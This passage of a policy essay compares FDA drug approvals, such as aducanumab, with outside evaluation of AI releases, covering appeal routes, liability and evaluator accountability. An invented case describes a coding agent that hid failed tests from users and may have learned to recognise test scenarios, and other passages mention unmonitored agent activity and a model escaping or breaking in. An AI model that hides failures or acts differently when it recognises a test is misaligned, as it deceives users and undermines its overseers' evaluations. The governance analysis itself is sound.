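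In September 2022, lecanemab, a drug similar to aducanumab, slowed patients' decline in a trial, which supports the FDA's view of amyloid. Two months later gantenerumab, another drug aimed at amyloid, failed in two trials. Neither result shows whether aducanumab worked, or whether the FDA had enough evidence to approve it in June 2021.

### Who imposed the consequences

Most of the consequences came from outside the FDA. The Cleveland Clinic and Mount Sinai declined to give patients the drug, and several insurers declined to pay for it. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, did the most damage in April 2022, when it limited coverage to people in approved studies. Biogen had expected Medicare to cover more than 85% of the drug's target patients.

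Biogen had projected that aducanumab would bring in up to $18 billion a year at its peak. In 2021 it earned $3 million from the drug and roughly halved the price, from $56,000 a year to $28,200. After Medicare's decision, it dismantled most of its sales operation. In January 2024 it announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the follow-up trial, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

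The FDA had given Biogen until August 2029 to finish that trial. It had justified approving a drug with uncertain benefits partly by requiring Biogen to resolve the uncertainty, which Biogen never did.

The official inquiries mainly affected procedure. A week before the approval, the FDA finished an internal review that found its contacts with Biogen appropriate, though more extensive than normal. The review criticised staff for writing a joint briefing document with the company while FDA reviewers still disagreed about the data. The House committees were harsher and found the process "rife with irregularities". Congress then allowed the FDA to require that follow-up trials be under way before granting accelerated approval.

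The health department's inspector general took until January 2025 to publish *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, which examined 24 drugs and raised concerns about three, including aducanumab. The inspector general found no malfeasance or systemic problems, according to BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025). The FDA agreed to keep better records of its meetings with companies but declined to set criteria that would send more accelerated approval applications to an internal council.

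AI has nothing quite like Medicare. A large customer can refuse to buy a model, but millions of people can start using it on launch day without anyone else's approval. A developer that uses a model only internally doesn't need customers.

### Did drugs approved after negative votes do worse?

Craven describes a 2022 study of FDA approvals by Daval, Ameet Sarpatwari and Kesselheim, which included ten drugs that advisory committees had voted against. Aducanumab was one of them. The committees had usually objected to the evidence on safety and effectiveness. In three cases they doubted that an improvement in a surrogate measure would benefit patients.

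Kesselheim was hardly neutral, since he had resigned over one of the ten, aducanumab. Jon Bigelow, who runs an industry group, said Kesselheim and his coauthors "may not be entirely impartial" about that drug, but thought their analysis reinforced wider concerns about the FDA's declining use of advisory committees (Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee* (2022)). Kesselheim's involvement matters little for the count, because anyone can check it against public records.

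The count doesn't show whether these drugs did worse than others, and no published comparison appears to have settled that. Their histories vary widely:

- **Selinexor** did well. The larger trial that its committee had wanted to wait for succeeded, and the FDA broadened the approval in 2020.
- **Panobinostat**, a cancer drug, left the US market in 2022 because its maker had not completed the required trials.
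- **Olaparib** became a standard treatment for some ovarian cancers. But in 2022 its maker withdrew the use that the FDA had first approved, after a later trial suggested that those patients might live longer on chemotherapy. The committee had voted on a different use.
- **Flibanserin**, a drug for low sexual desire in women, arguably doesn't belong on the list, because a second committee supported it before the FDA approved it.

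To find out whether negative votes predict trouble, researchers would have to compare drugs approved despite a negative vote with similar drugs that won their votes. Both groups would need to treat similar diseases and have equally strong trial evidence, the same approval route and the same number of years on the market. All other new drugs would be a poor comparison group, because committees tend to see the hard cases.

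The approval route matters a great deal. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* covers 57 accelerated approvals for conditions other than cancer. About three quarters later became regular approvals, but one in five follow-up trials failed to meet the FDA's requirements. An FDA review of 93 cancer approvals found that only 55% had met their follow-up requirements. The length of follow-up also matters, since one of the 57 approvals ended for lack of effectiveness only after 136 months.

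Researchers also have to choose the right outcome to measure. *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions* (Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues, 2023) examined disputes among the FDA's own reviewers over 174 new drugs. The FDA later took safety action, such as adding a warning, on 38% of the drugs that reviewers had disagreed about and 62% of the others. The study suggests that the disputed drugs may have had fewer unexpected safety problems because the disputes led the FDA to take precautions early. These drugs more often carried a boxed warning from the start. But there is less room to add a warning to a drug that already has a strong one, so fewer safety actions don't necessarily mean fewer injured patients.

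Ten drugs are too few in any case to reliably detect a difference in failure rates. If 10% of comparable drugs fail and the true rate for drugs with negative votes is 30%, a study of ten such drugs would detect the difference at the usual significance level only about a third of the time.

### Where an evaluator can take an unresolved warning

The FDA's advisers had no formal way to appeal, so three of them resigned. An AI evaluator could agree on a way to appeal before starting work. Charnock and colleagues describe four arrangements for handling serious findings from an embedded assessment. These arrangements would work just as well for advice about release.

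In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator gives its advice to the company, with no agreed next step if the company rejects it. This can work when the fix is easy. METR's first pilot at Anthropic seems to have had no formal escalation procedure, and the company took less than a day to fix a bug that had left some of its agents' activity unmonitored. The arrangement would probably work much less well for advice that delays a launch, because the evaluator could do little if the company refused.

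A developer can make a senior safety employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, formally responsible for responding to the evaluator's recommendation. At least one person then can't claim they didn't know about it. But that employee might play down a difficult finding to protect their standing in the company, or might agree with the evaluator but lack the authority to stop the launch.

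The next level is the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Such a body can overrule managers only if it has real power over them, is independent enough to use that power, and hears about the problem in time. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator that isn't continuously present may not discover until its next review that the company ignored a concern.

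In exceptional cases, the evaluator could send a largely unredacted report to a government agency. The agency may be able to investigate or order a fix, but developers may refuse to give access to evaluators who could report them. The agency also needs the expertise to understand the report and the legal power to act on it. CAISI, for example, currently can't block a release.

Charnock and colleagues recommend going through these levels in order, and protecting individual evaluators who blow the whistle if the agreed route fails. Going in order makes sense for gaps in a company's monitoring, which may take months to fix, but it could easily take too long when a launch is two weeks away. A deadline at each level would help. If the safety officer had two working days to answer and the board committee had three, an evaluator could still reach the government a week before the launch.

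### A record of an overruled recommendation

Whoever hears the appeal needs to know the decider's reasons. The FDA does not routinely explain how it uses its committees' advice, as Daval and Kesselheim note, and if it doesn't approve a drug, it doesn't respond to the advice at all. It made an exception for aducanumab, including in its medical review a "response and rebuttal" to the committee's concerns. Daval, Sarpatwari and Kesselheim consider this a prototype for future disagreements. The rebuttal made it easier for critics to identify exactly where they thought the agency had gone wrong.

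The table shows what such a record might contain for an invented AI release. A company called Halden wants to launch its model Halden 3 as a coding agent, and an evaluator called Northgate has advised against it. The risk figures come from the earlier example.

| Entry | Halden's record, 14 April |
|---|---|
| Advice | On 2 April Northgate advised against release. In 18 of 200 test runs, the model hid failed software tests from the user. |
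| Disputed premise | Halden believes that retraining removed the cause. Northgate thinks the model may only have learned to recognise this kind of scenario. |
| Evidence relied on | The retrained model hid failures in 2 of 400 new scenarios, all written by Halden's staff. |
| Internal dissent | Halden's head of testing opposes release until Northgate has tested the final version. |
| Estimated risk | 34% after the advice and 9% after retraining, if retraining works three times in four. Halden set its threshold at 10% in January. |
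| Reason for not waiting | Halden 3 fixes a security flaw in the model that customers use now. |
| Conditions | Northgate gets the final version on launch day. Until it finishes a retest, the agent can't change live systems without a person's approval. |
| Person responsible | Helen Marsh, chief executive. The board's safety committee will question her on 20 April. |
| Events that reopen the decision | Halden suspends the agent if Northgate finds hidden failures in more than 2% of runs, or if a hidden failure damages a customer's system. Permission to sell the agent expires on 12 May unless Northgate has finished its retest. |

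A board member who knew little about training models could still find the weak points. The estimate that retraining works three times in four matters most, because if the success rate were below about 71%, the remaining risk would exceed Halden's own threshold. The 400 new scenarios are less reassuring than they look, since the people who wrote them work for the company that wants to launch.

Halden's biggest mistake may be using the 10% threshold, which applies to shelving a model altogether. In the earlier example, a two-week delay for more tests was better than immediate release whenever the risk was above about 4%, and Halden's estimate is 9%. Immediate release makes sense only if the delay would do more than twice as much harm as that example assumed. The security flaw might justify launching now, but Marsh should have to explain how serious it is and why Halden can't fix it in the old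 model.

The expiry date avoids the problem with aducanumab's follow-up trial, which was that Biogen could keep selling the drug for years before anyone had an answer. Halden loses its permission in four weeks if nobody finishes the test. Halden could still break its promise, so the board or a regulator would need the power to enforce the date.

### Legal liability

A rejected warning can also become evidence in court. In an American negligence case, the injured person generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. This is much easier if an evaluator had warned in writing about the behaviour that caused the harm. A record like Halden's could help either side, because it would prove both that the company knew about the problem and that it investigated.

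The drawback is that a company might prefer not to know what an evaluation would find. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be reluctant to share board minutes and incident reports with evaluators, because a court may be able to compel their disclosure. A developer could also avoid commissioning an evaluation at all. Courts could discourage this by treating a failure to test as careless in itself. Legislators could also impose strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Skipping an evaluation would then save the company very little, and a warning from evaluators could help it avoid an expensive accident.

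Several American proposals would change who can sue and for what. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which could cover an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue developers under federal product liability law over defective designs or inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, would instead shield developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their AI, provided the developers publish certain technical information.

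Under new EU rules for products sold from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product and an injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court can presume that its product was defective. A developer that withholds an evaluator's report could therefore lose the case.

Liability could also change the release decision. In the earlier example, the developer that counted only a ninth of the loss had a risk threshold of 50%. If the law made it bear half the loss, its threshold would fall to about 18%, and it would hold back a model with a 34% risk. Liability works this way only for harms that the developer can afford to pay for and that victims can trace to its model. It is weakest for the risks that evaluators worry about most, because a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer long before it had compensated everyone.

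### The evaluator's own accountability

The same principle applies to evaluators. The good evaluator in the example misses 40% of unacceptable models even when it does everything right, so missing a dangerous model doesn't prove that an evaluator did bad work. An evaluator is at fault if it skipped tests it had promised to run, hid how little access it had, or stated a conclusion more confidently than its evidence allowed.

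Punishing evaluators only for missed dangers would make them warn about nearly everything, and developers would soon learn to ignore the warnings. But false alarms are hard to count, because when a developer follows a warning and shelves the model, nobody finds out whether the warning was right.

Tests with planted flaws would partly solve this. The good evaluator would catch about 12 of 20 models with a planted flaw, and the one with poor access would catch about four. The good evaluator would also raise about three false alarms on 50 clean models. These numbers would be rough, and planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A developer would still learn more from them than from an evaluator's reputation, and evaluators could publish them alongside their advice.

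Evaluators can also cause harm by testing. Charnock and colleagues want developers to grant a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within an agreed scope. Without one, an evaluator might avoid aggressive tests or soften its conclusions for fear of a lawsuit. But a developer can't give up other people's right to sue, and an outside team's test could cause the same kind of damage as the Hugging Face break-in. The contract should therefore specify who monitors the test, who can stop it, and who compensates outsiders if the model escapes.
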